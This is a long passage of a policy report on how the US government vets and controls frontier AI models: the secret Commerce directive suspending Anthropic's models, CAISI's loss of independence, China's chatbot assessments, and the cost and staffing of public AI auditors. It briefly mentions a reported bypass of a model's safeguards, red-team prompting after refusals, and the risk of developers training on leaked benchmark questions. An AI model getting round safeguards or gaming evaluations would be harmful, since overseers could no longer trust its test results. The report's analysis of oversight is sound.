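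The government hasn't published the directive, so most of what is known about it comes from Anthropic, the company that received it. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It also said the US government had helped test the safeguards in the weeks before launch.

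The legal basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The Act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department has often used these letters to stop shipments of chips to China, but it had never issued one this broad.

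Both models returned on 1 July, according to the legal publication Lawfare. Londoño (2026) writes in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* that Fable came back with tighter safeguards after private talks between Anthropic and the White House.

It is unclear whether officials singled out Anthropic because of its quarrel with the Pentagon. Just Security treats that as speculation, and the Brennan Center notes that the administration's allies deny it. OpenAI's experience counts somewhat against it. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Officials therefore seem to have worried about a class of models, not just one company they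 disliked. But the government made a request of OpenAI and gave Anthropic an order, and OpenAI complied two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether the two companies were treated equally.

Critics on the left and right largely agree about this. Londoño, of the libertarian Cato Institute, opposes vetting AI models as the FDA vets drugs, but argues that the current system may be worse because the FDA at least has to decide on technical grounds through an established process. The Foundation for American Innovation, which leans right, called the programme involuntary licensing in all but name. The Center for American Progress, on the left, concedes that another administration might also have acted against Mythos. It worries about what officials could do in secret, such as approving the Republican National Committee as a trusted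 partner before an election and leaving out the Democrats. The centre offers this as a hypothetical, without evidence that it has happened.

### A seven-page secret

The administration finished its voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline but didn't publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right then asked the White House to release the framework, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

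Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the Trump administration's AI testing framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the group's fear that officials can now choose which companies may release products and which customers get them first. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government reached an agreement with the group that month, then declined to hand over the key documents.

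With its refusal, dated 30 October, the government listed the 30 records (60 pages) it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list. One record is the framework itself, which is seven pages long. Another 28 are messages telling AI companies which partners may have early access to a model, and the government says these names come from confidential customer lists. The last is a draft executive order. The government cites it as its record of the programme's legal authority and withholds it partly as privileged legal advice.

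Withholding the customer lists is reasonable, but withholding the framework is harder to justify. The government says disclosing the framework could cause "grave damage to national security", and withholds it partly under an exemption that applies only to classified information. Either officials classified the framework after August or the earlier description of it was wrong. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

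### CAISI and the White House

Over the same months, the White House became more involved with CAISI. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, science policy head Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to co-manage it, according to a report by The Information summarised in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

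By late June the press was reporting that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its evaluations. On 30 June Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Kratsios and Cairncross asking them to let it resume as far as possible (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Budd supports the NSA's role and the need to protect infrastructure. But he argues that CAISI's reports of security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek helped American businesses avoid them, and that outside researchers build on published findings.

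When Trump announced the AI companies' accord in late September, he also promised a board to oversee the safety of AI tools. He didn't say who would sit on it, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact*. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. That month he also made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar, to coordinate efforts to keep America in the lead.

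According to Reuters' summary, dated 12 October, the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. An unnamed White House official said that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor and that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to decisions. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, in a story PBS News carried as *AP sources* (2026). By then the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' version of the story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

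None of these reports shows that anyone changed a CAISI finding or suppressed a particular result because it was embarrassing. The coordination argument is also plausible, since the White House was deciding how models could be released and needed test results quickly. But a tester who works for the person making the decision cannot easily disagree in public. If CAISI judged a model dangerous and the White House approved it anyway, the public might never learn about the disagreement.

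### When the test covers political opinions

The June order limits its benchmark to hacking ability. A year earlier, in July 2025, Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order about what models say. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to give accurate answers to factual questions and admit uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out.

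The order covers what the government buys, and it says the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. A customer can reasonably refuse a chatbot that lectures its staff. But "neutral" has no agreed measure, so whoever grades the answers has a lot of discretion, and the order itself isn't neutral because it singles out one side's ideas. The danger would be much greater if the officials who controlled a model's release also graded its politics. The Center for American Progress finds it "easy to imagine" them secretly making demands about content a condition of release, but it doesn't report that this has happened.

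In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models it used for comparison. This is useful information for buyers, but it also means that CAISI already has a method for scoring a model's politics, which someone could use against American developers.

China openly includes political criteria in its AI assessments. Since August 2023 its rules have required chatbots offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". A service that could shape public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before launch. In 2024 a national standards committee, TC260, published the assessment criteria, and a national standard based on them took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is political and includes inciting people to overthrow the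 socialist system and damaging the country's image. The others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of individual rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine.

| What the tester checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to a bank of at least 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
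| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The test in the last row stops a developer from passing by making its chatbot refuse anything sensitive. The questions the chatbot should answer include some about China's political system, history and national heroes, so it has to discuss these subjects in an acceptable way. In a sample of 300 questions it should answer, it can refuse at most 15.

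The developer runs these tests or hires someone to run them, then sends the results to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials do their own tests before the national office decides. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that many of the officials' questions concerned political sensitivities and President Xi Jinping. An employee of one company told the paper that its model had failed the first time for reasons that weren't very clear, and that the company had to ask its peers what to change. The process took months.

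China has therefore published more exact pass marks for political speech than the United States has for hacking. That helps developers prepare, but it doesn't help a user who wants an honest answer about the Tiananmen Square massacre. Publishing criteria protects companies from arbitrary treatment much better than it protects the public from bad criteria. A statute can guard against bad criteria by listing what the auditor may test. The FRONTIER Act does this fairly well, because its definition of catastrophic risk requires deaths, serious injuries or large property losses, which leaves an auditor little room to fail a model over opinions in its answers.

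### What the Supreme Court has left of independence

State audit offices get much of their independence from guaranteed tenure, but Congress can now give the head of an executive agency very little protection from removal. The PCAOB's history shows how that protection disappeared.

Congress gave members of the accounting board two layers of protection from removal. The SEC could remove a board member only for good cause, and the president was thought to need good cause to remove an SEC commissioner. Beckstead and Watts, a small Nevada accounting firm that the board had criticised after an inspection, joined a lawsuit challenging this arrangement. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the two layers together left the president unable to hold the board accountable. It struck down the protection for board members but left the board's powers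 intact.

The SEC has since been able to dismiss board members at will, and appointees of both parties have remade the board. In December 2017, under Clayton, who is now Trump's AI czar, the SEC announced five new members. In 2021, under Biden appointee Gary Gensler, it removed the board's chair and sought candidates for every seat. In July 2025, Erica Williams resigned as the board's chair at the request of the SEC's new Republican chair, Paul Atkins, and the SEC has since replaced most of the board.

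Republicans in Congress had meanwhile tried to abolish the board. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have given the board's work to the SEC. The Senate's parliamentarian advised that the clause didn't belong in a budget bill that could pass with a simple majority, so senators dropped it. Because the objection was procedural, the board's opponents can try again.

In June 2026, *Trump v. Slaughter* removed the remaining layer of protection against dismissal. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, without claiming good cause, and the Supreme Court sided with him. A president who wants a different accounting board can now replace SEC commissioners who resist, and their successors can replace the board. An AI commission with the same structure would be just as exposed. The Federal Reserve may be a special case, since the court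 called it uniquely structured in a 2025 order, but few people would expect the court to say the same of a new AI agency.

Congress could instead put an AI auditor in the legislative branch, alongside the Government Accountability Office. The auditor could examine developers and publish reports, but it couldn't order anyone to withdraw a model, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an officer whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power. Separating the examiner from the enforcer might be a good thing, because if the White House ignored a warning, it would have to do so publicly.

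A president can't dismiss state officials either. An audit requirement like the one in Illinois would give the public a second source of findings, which is a reason to regret that the FRONTIER Act would block it.

### Safeguards that don't depend on tenure

*Slaughter* concerns who can be dismissed. Congress can still decide where an agency's money comes from, what the agency must publish and who can sue it.

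Independent funding protects an agency from a hostile legislature, but much less from a hostile director. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its budget from the Federal Reserve, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau wouldn't need its next payment. To prevent this at an AI auditor, a law would have to make both the levy that funds it and a minimum number of examinations compulsory.

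A duty to publish on a fixed date seems more promising. In August 2025 Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Erika McEntarfer, hours after a report of weak job growth. The bureau announces its release dates well in advance, so the report was already out when he fired her. CAISI has no such timetable, so nobody could point to a missed date when it stopped publishing. An AI auditor could be required to release a short result for each model, say, 30 days after testing ends, withholding any technical details that would help an attacker. The public could then see when a result was missing.

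Having more than one overseer also makes a suppressed finding more likely to come out. UK AISI and the European Commission don't answer to the White House, and either might publish what CAISI doesn't. But this protection depends on their access, as Britain found in September.

### An emergency order, day by day

Court review may matter most when the government wants to stop a model quickly. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the bill before the House sets out the procedure in detail. Suppose the Act had been law on 12 June 2026 and the Secretary had used this power against Fable.

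| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 June | The Secretary serves a provisional order that explains its preliminary basis and what would end it |
| 15 June | Congress must have a copy by now |
| 22 June | Last day for Anthropic to request a hearing |
| 22 July | Latest date for the Secretary's decision, if Anthropic applied on the last day |
| 27 July | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |

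The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time. At the hearing, the Secretary must show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. The Secretary can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the current facts. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within 10 days. The court can overturn the order if it is arbitrary or unlawful, and the developer can appeal the court's decision. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

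This would be a clear improvement on a secret letter. Anthropic would have received reasons, evidence and a hearing, and the Secretary would have had to publish any final order, with redactions. By Anthropic's account, the demonstration had revealed only minor flaws, which the Secretary would have had trouble presenting as a catastrophic risk.

The bill still has weak points. Courts could hear only constitutional claims against a provisional order until a final one replaced it, so the Secretary could keep a model off the market for up to 45 days without a judge reviewing the evidence. Fable, by comparison, was back after 19 days. The Secretary would choose the hearing officer and wouldn't have to publish a provisional order. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before a final order only "if the Secretary has published methods" that bear on the question, which is a reason not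 to publish any. The Secretary must also consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, who oversees the auditors, but can ignore the advice.

The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An action that breaks the rule would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue immediately. But the rule applies only when the official's stated reason is such a risk, so a Secretary who cited only foreign access to a sensitive technology could argue that export controls were still available. Congress could close this gap by applying the same procedure to any order that takes a released model off the market, whatever the stated reason.

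### Are licensed private auditors any safer?

A president can't dismiss a private auditor's staff, which is an advantage after *Slaughter*. But under the FRONTIER Act, private auditors would need a licence from the Under Secretary, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if, for instance, new technology had made the auditor's methods obsolete, and AI changes every few months, so an official could claim this about almost any auditor.

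Governments can put heavy pressure on private professionals. In 2025, President Trump issued orders against several American law firms that had represented his opponents or employed people he disliked, threatening the firms' security clearances and access to federal buildings. Four firms sued and won in the district courts. Nine others made deals with the White House, promising free legal work worth nearly a billion dollars in total. AI auditors would be easier to pressure than these firms because they would be smaller, would need a licence to do the work at all, and would need security clearances for the most sensitive weapons tests.

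Private auditors would still have some protection that CAISI's staff lack. The Under Secretary could revoke a licence only on grounds set out in the Act, and the auditor could challenge the decision in court. Because the developer would get each report at the same time as the government, an official couldn't rewrite it without the developer knowing. But the Act exempts the government's copies of the reports and supporting materials from freedom of information requests. If the developer and the Under Secretary both wanted to keep a finding from the public, the public would have only the developer's summary and redacted copy of the report.

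Several changes would make the licence less useful as a threat. The law could require an expert panel to agree before the Under Secretary revoked a licence, and could let an auditor keep working during an appeal unless a court found an urgent danger. Licences could run for a fixed number of years. The auditor, instead of the developer, could publish the summary of its work. Congress could give a public auditor most of these protections too, but not the one that comes with private employment, which is that the president can't fire the person who wrote the report.

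## Can government recruit and keep qualified AI auditors?

A public auditor with secure funding and a duty to publish still needs people who can run the tests, and AI companies pay such people very well. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that many of UK AISI's staff gave up packages worth millions of dollars. The institute pays staff below its senior leaders at most £145,000 a year. Anthropic's advertisements for research engineers in 2025 offered base salaries above $300,000, plus shares.

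### What the AI bodies have to spend

UK AISI had about 100 employees in May 2026 and £360 million of government backing, which seems to cover several years. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million. This year's advertisement for a director, Jobsgopublic's *Director AISI*, offered a salary of £100,000 to £162,500.

CAISI has a much smaller budget. Congress gave it $10 million for 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's working budget at about $15 million by adding half of a two-year federal loan. IFP assumes a technical salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary civil-service scale in Washington, and a full cost of about $350,000 per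 employee. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people, with nothing left for computing. On 30 September, NIST's careers page listed six CAISI teams, none of which was hiring. The page also listed US citizenship as a requirement, which rules out many of the field's researchers.

The EU AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July. The office hires many specialists as contract agents, on an EU pay scale that starts at roughly €4,000 a month before allowances.

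IFP estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the president's AI Action Plan, or $26 million for a minimal version. The White House asked for $27 million for 2027, but it prepared that request before Claude Mythos Preview came out. IFP also calculates that CAISI would get $850 million a year if it received the same share of government spending as UK AISI. That comparison isn't very useful, because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one.

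In June, Jay Obernolte proposed an amendment to his bill that would have raised CAISI's funding from $20 million a year to $100 million. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported it, but he withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need. At a hearing in July, he still expected the right figure to be close to $100 million.

### Directors who left within months

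CAISI had a leadership problem that money wouldn't have solved. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took over as director in April and left within a week. In a Washington Post report summarised by InternetUA, sources said officials had pushed him out because of his work at Anthropic, which was then fighting the administration. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced him and resigned in July after three months. Nobody gave a reason, according to 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s'en va* (2026). *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took charge temporarily.

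If the account of Burns's exit is right, a government that quarrels with an AI developer may distrust everyone who has worked there. That would make it harder to recruit auditors, because the people who know most about frontier models have usually worked for a frontier developer.

UK AISI has also changed leaders, but some stayed in government. Ollie Ilott, a former director, became the science department's interim director general for AI, according to Civil Service World's *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, became its vice-chair in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

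### How Britain got round its own hiring rules

British civil servants are normally hired through open competition, which is slow. AI companies often take a week from application to first day, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The commission, which regulates civil-service hiring, therefore gave UK AISI "class approvals". These let the institute fill certain kinds of job without an open competition or case-by-case permission, as long as it gives candidates several technical and behavioural interviews and reports whom it hired. The commission expanded the pilot once it trusted the institute's reporting, and has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

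*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with bringing top technical talent into government despite lower salaries. So government can recruit at least about a hundred of these people, but whether it can keep them is less certain. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 senior-paid appointments at the institute between April and October 2025, including the heads of testing and alignment and the chief information security officer. All 15 were 24-month temporary appointments. Unless the institute extends these contracts or the holders win permanent posts, it will have to replace much of its senior technical staff during 2027.

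### Where "hundreds" of staff comes from

Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body directly auditing advanced AI in a jurisdiction like the United States would need hundreds of auditing staff. They divide the number of officials who audit an older industry by that industry's US revenue, then multiply by $25 billion, their 2024 figure for US advanced AI revenue.

| Industry | Public audit staff | Revenue | Staff per $1 billion | Scaled to AI |
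|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (FAA) | 1,822 | $63 billion | 28.9 | 723 |
| Medical devices (FDA) | 1,207 | $185 billion | 6.5 | 163 |
| Nuclear cybersecurity (NRC) | 36 | $0.36 billion | 66.7 | 1,667 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | 11 | $0.81 billion | 13.6 | 340 |
| Company accounts | 2 | $145 billion | 0.01 | Under 1 |

Some of these figures are unreliable. Dividing 36 nuclear staff by $0.36 billion gives 100 staff per billion dollars, not 66.7. The corrected rate would mean 2,500 AI auditors. The figure for company accounts counts only two officials at the SEC and leaves out the PCAOB. Adding the 480 staff that PCAOB inspections require would raise the scaled figure to 83.

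A bigger weakness, which Stein and colleagues partly concede, is that revenue is a poor guide to the number of audits needed. If a developer doubles its sales without releasing another model, the formula still doubles its auditors.

As a check on the result, 11 people from AI companies, regulators, universities and non-profits estimated how much work it takes to audit one model. For critical risks, their answers ranged from 10 to 100 people working for a month on each of four kinds of test, such as attacks by weapons experts. That totals about 3 to 33 person-years per model, so a body that tested ten models a year would need roughly 33 to 333 people for those tests alone. The range is wide, but most of it is well above CAISI's present resources.

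### An estimate for the United States

A simpler way to estimate how many staff a public auditor needs is to count the tests. Suppose the US has six frontier developers, each with four major releases a year, and the auditor tests each release for five dangers. That makes 120 tests a year. If each test takes six people five weeks, the total is 3,600 staff-weeks, or 80 people working 45 weeks a year.

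The auditor also needs people to build new tests, say 12 for each danger (60 in total), and a permanent team of five to follow each developer's security and governance (30 in total). This brings the technical staff to 170. With one support worker for every eight technical staff, the middle of IFP's range, the total is 191.

At $350,000 each, those people cost $67 million a year. IFP adds 10 percent for other overheads, then 10 percent of that subtotal for contractors and 8 percent of it for computing, which brings the total to about $87 million a year.

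The next table changes one assumption at a time. Unless the row says otherwise, other costs rise and fall with the number of staff.

| Assumption | Starting value and basis | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 6, from Stein and colleagues | 3: $59m | 10: $124m |
| Major releases per developer each year | 4, a guess from Anthropic's pace in 2026 | 2: $66m | 8: $128m |
| Dangers tested per release | 5, a guess | 3: $58m | 8: $130m |
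| Staff-weeks per test | 30, a guess | 10: $60m | 200: $319m |
| Test builders per danger | 12, a guess | 6: $72m | 24: $118m |
| Permanent team per developer | 5, a guess | None: $72m | 15: $118m |
| Technical salary | $195,200, from IFP | Not varied | Doubled: $120m |
| Computing per test | $49,000, implied by IFP's 8 percent | Not varied | $500,000: $141m |

The estimate depends most on the number of staff-weeks per test. The high case, 50 people for four weeks, is near the middle of the range that Stein and colleagues' experts gave, and would require about 700 staff. Even the bottom of that range, ten people for a month, gives an estimate of $105 million. The starting value is lower because an auditor can rerun many tests with small changes, but nobody has published good data on how long these tests take.

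The release count is at least plausible, since UK AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models with a much smaller staff than this by the time DSIT, its parent department, published its 2025–26 annual report. Computing may well cost more than IFP allows. UK AISI warned in July that low-budget tests can understate a model's hacking ability and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

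The total is close to IFP's $84 million, but this only weakly confirms the estimate, because the estimate uses IFP's unit costs and IFP's budget also pays for other work. The estimate does show that $20 million a year wouldn't pay for routine testing of every major American release on any line of the table.

### Do future jobs make examiners lenient?

An examiner on a two-year contract has to think about the next job, and the best offers may come from the companies under examination. Economists have two theories about how this revolving door affects examiners' work. One is that examiners go easy on companies that might hire them. The other is that they are tougher, because a hard, skilful examination is the best way to show employers their expertise.

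*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) tested both theories on 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Its measures of toughness included the share of investors' losses the SEC recovered and whether the agency named the chief executive as a defendant. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC had generally been tougher, although some subgroups showed signs of leniency. This mostly supports the second theory, but another possible explanation is that able lawyers both win more and get better job offers.

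*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) tracks the careers of American bank regulators through their published CVs. Regulators left for private jobs more often in booms, and better-educated staff had especially short stays. More regulators also left when enforcement was intense, the opposite of what we'd expect if banks were rewarding leniency with jobs. Lucca and colleagues think this fits a "schooling" explanation, in which strict and complicated rules make a former regulator's knowledge more valuable. That is better than leniency, but it could give regulators a reason to favour complicated rules. The study tracks staff movements, not individual decisions, so it can't rule out favours in particular cases. Agarwal and colleagues' study of bank ratings didn't support the leniency theory either.

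For AI, the effect of future job prospects on auditors' leniency probably depends on the task. Testers who break a model's safeguards demonstrate a skill that impresses employers. UK AISI's team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, and failing would probably not have made its leader more employable. Deciding whether a result is bad enough to delay a release displays much less skill and annoys the developer much more, so if the prospect of a job does make auditors more lenient, it is more likely to do so in these decisions.

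### The stolen inspection lists

A former examiner can also misuse what they know. In 2015 KPMG, which had been doing badly in PCAOB inspections, hired Brian Sweet from the board's inspection staff. Sweet took confidential files with him and told KPMG which of its audits the board would inspect that year. Cynthia Holder passed him more information while she was still at the board, then joined KPMG too. Another PCAOB employee, Jeffrey Wada, leaked the 2016 and 2017 inspection plans while hoping for a job at the firm.

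KPMG staff used one of the lists to review audits again before the inspectors arrived. In 2017 a KPMG partner who had received a tip reported it inside the firm, and KPMG told the regulators. Federal prosecutors charged six people. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC $50 million to settle this case and a separate one over staff cheating on training exams.

The case also makes research on such moves harder to interpret. Hendricks, Landsman and Peña-Romera (2022) studied what happens to firms' inspection reports and audit quality in *The Revolving Door between Large Audit Firms and the PCAOB*. If a firm hires an inspector and then gets better reports, it may have learned to do better audits, or only which files to tidy before an inspection. Comparing inspected audits with audits that were not selected for inspection would help to distinguish these explanations.

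A secret benchmark would be even more valuable to an AI developer than an inspection list, because the developer could train its next model on the questions. An institute could limit each tester to the questions for one danger and replace those questions when the tester leaves for a developer. This is expensive because good tests take months to build, but it leaves testers free to change jobs.

### Moves between the institutes and the developers

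People have already moved between AI companies and government in both directions. Geoffrey Irving came to UK AISI from Google DeepMind, Jade Leung came from OpenAI, and Collin Burns went from Anthropic to CAISI. In the other direction, Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who created the British institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft the same year.

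None of these moves is evidence of favouritism. Too few moves have occurred, and too few verdicts on individual models have been published, to repeat in AI the study by deHaan and colleagues. Institutes could make such a study possible by recording who worked on each evaluation and where they went next.

### What the remedies would cost in recruitment

Higher pay is the most direct remedy. Doubling the salaries of all 170 technical staff in the estimate would add only about $33 million a year. That still wouldn't match the largest private offers, but UK AISI's experience suggests that some people will take a large pay cut for this work. IFP describes special authorities that already let CAISI pay senior researchers more than the ordinary cap. But higher pay also invites political attack. The PCAOB sits outside the civil-service scales, and its chair's salary of about $673,000 in 2024 was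 an easy target for the board's opponents.

An industry levy would make funding steadier without deterring candidates. Split among six developers, $87 million comes to $14.5 million each, less than 1 percent of yearly revenue for any company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier. Stein and colleagues favour a mix of public money and fees. Voluntary support is a worse source because companies can withdraw it. For instance, OpenAI and Anthropic will supply up to £200 million in model credits to Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, alongside public funding. Such support would be awkward for an auditor, though it is reasonable for a research lab.

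**Secondments** bring in experts who would not apply for a permanent government job. Britain's competition authority borrows lawyers from private firms for five to eight months. But a tester on loan from an AI developer would see rivals' secrets and then return to that developer. Borrowing from universities, intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories is safer, though few of their staff know how to build a frontier model.

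**Cooling-off periods** deter the people a public auditor most wants to hire. Suppose a tester earns £145,000 a year for two years and then can't join any AI developer for a year. If nobody else hires them during that third year, their pay averages about £97,000 a year over the three years. The government could pay their salary for the third year, but this would raise the cost of each two-year appointment by half.

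Britain's current rules are milder. Under the government's *Business appointment rules for Crown servants guidance*, they apply for one year after leaving to middle and junior grades and for two years to most senior civil servants, who need to apply for permission only in certain circumstances. But Pat McFadden, the minister who announced a reform of the process, called it "too slow" in Civil Service World's *Revolving-doors shakeup*. Stuart (2026), who heads the Civil Service Commission, wrote in February that long waits can discourage people from engaging with the process at all. For testers, a short ban on working with the company they examined, and a decision within days on any other job, would probably protect the auditor and burden staff much less than a general ban.

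**Banning shares in developers** is harder to avoid, because someone with a fortune in one company's stock can't credibly judge it or its rivals, but it can be very expensive for the recruit. Ian Hogarth, the tech investor who chairs UK AISI, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 a valuation of $900 billion seemed possible. At that valuation, ignoring dilution, a £10,000 stake from the start of 2023 would have grown to £2.25 million. American officials who have to sell assets can sometimes defer the capital gains tax, which slightly reduces the loss. An institute could let junior staff keep their shares and exclude them from work on the company and its competitors, but with six developers that would leave them little to do.

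**Sharing institutes between countries** would reduce the number of specialists each government needs. Several other institutes already use Inspect, UK AISI's free software for running evaluations. UK AISI can also hire foreigners. An American, Xander Davies, leads its red team, which attacks models to find weaknesses. A joint institute could similarly share tools and hire internationally for tests that use public knowledge. For classified weapons tests, it would have fewer candidates than any national body, because each country would have to trust the others' staff.

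**AI tools** could reduce the staff time each test takes, which is the assumption that affects the estimate most. Davies's team already uses an algorithm to send a model thousands of prompts after its first refusals. IFP describes evaluators reading hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to check a score, and another model could do the first read. Reducing the work from 30 to 10 staff-weeks per test would save $27 million a year if computing costs didn't rise. But a person would still have to notice when the checking model had overlooked the same problem as the model under test, so the institute would need fewer people to run routine tests but about as many senior staff, who are the hardest to hire.
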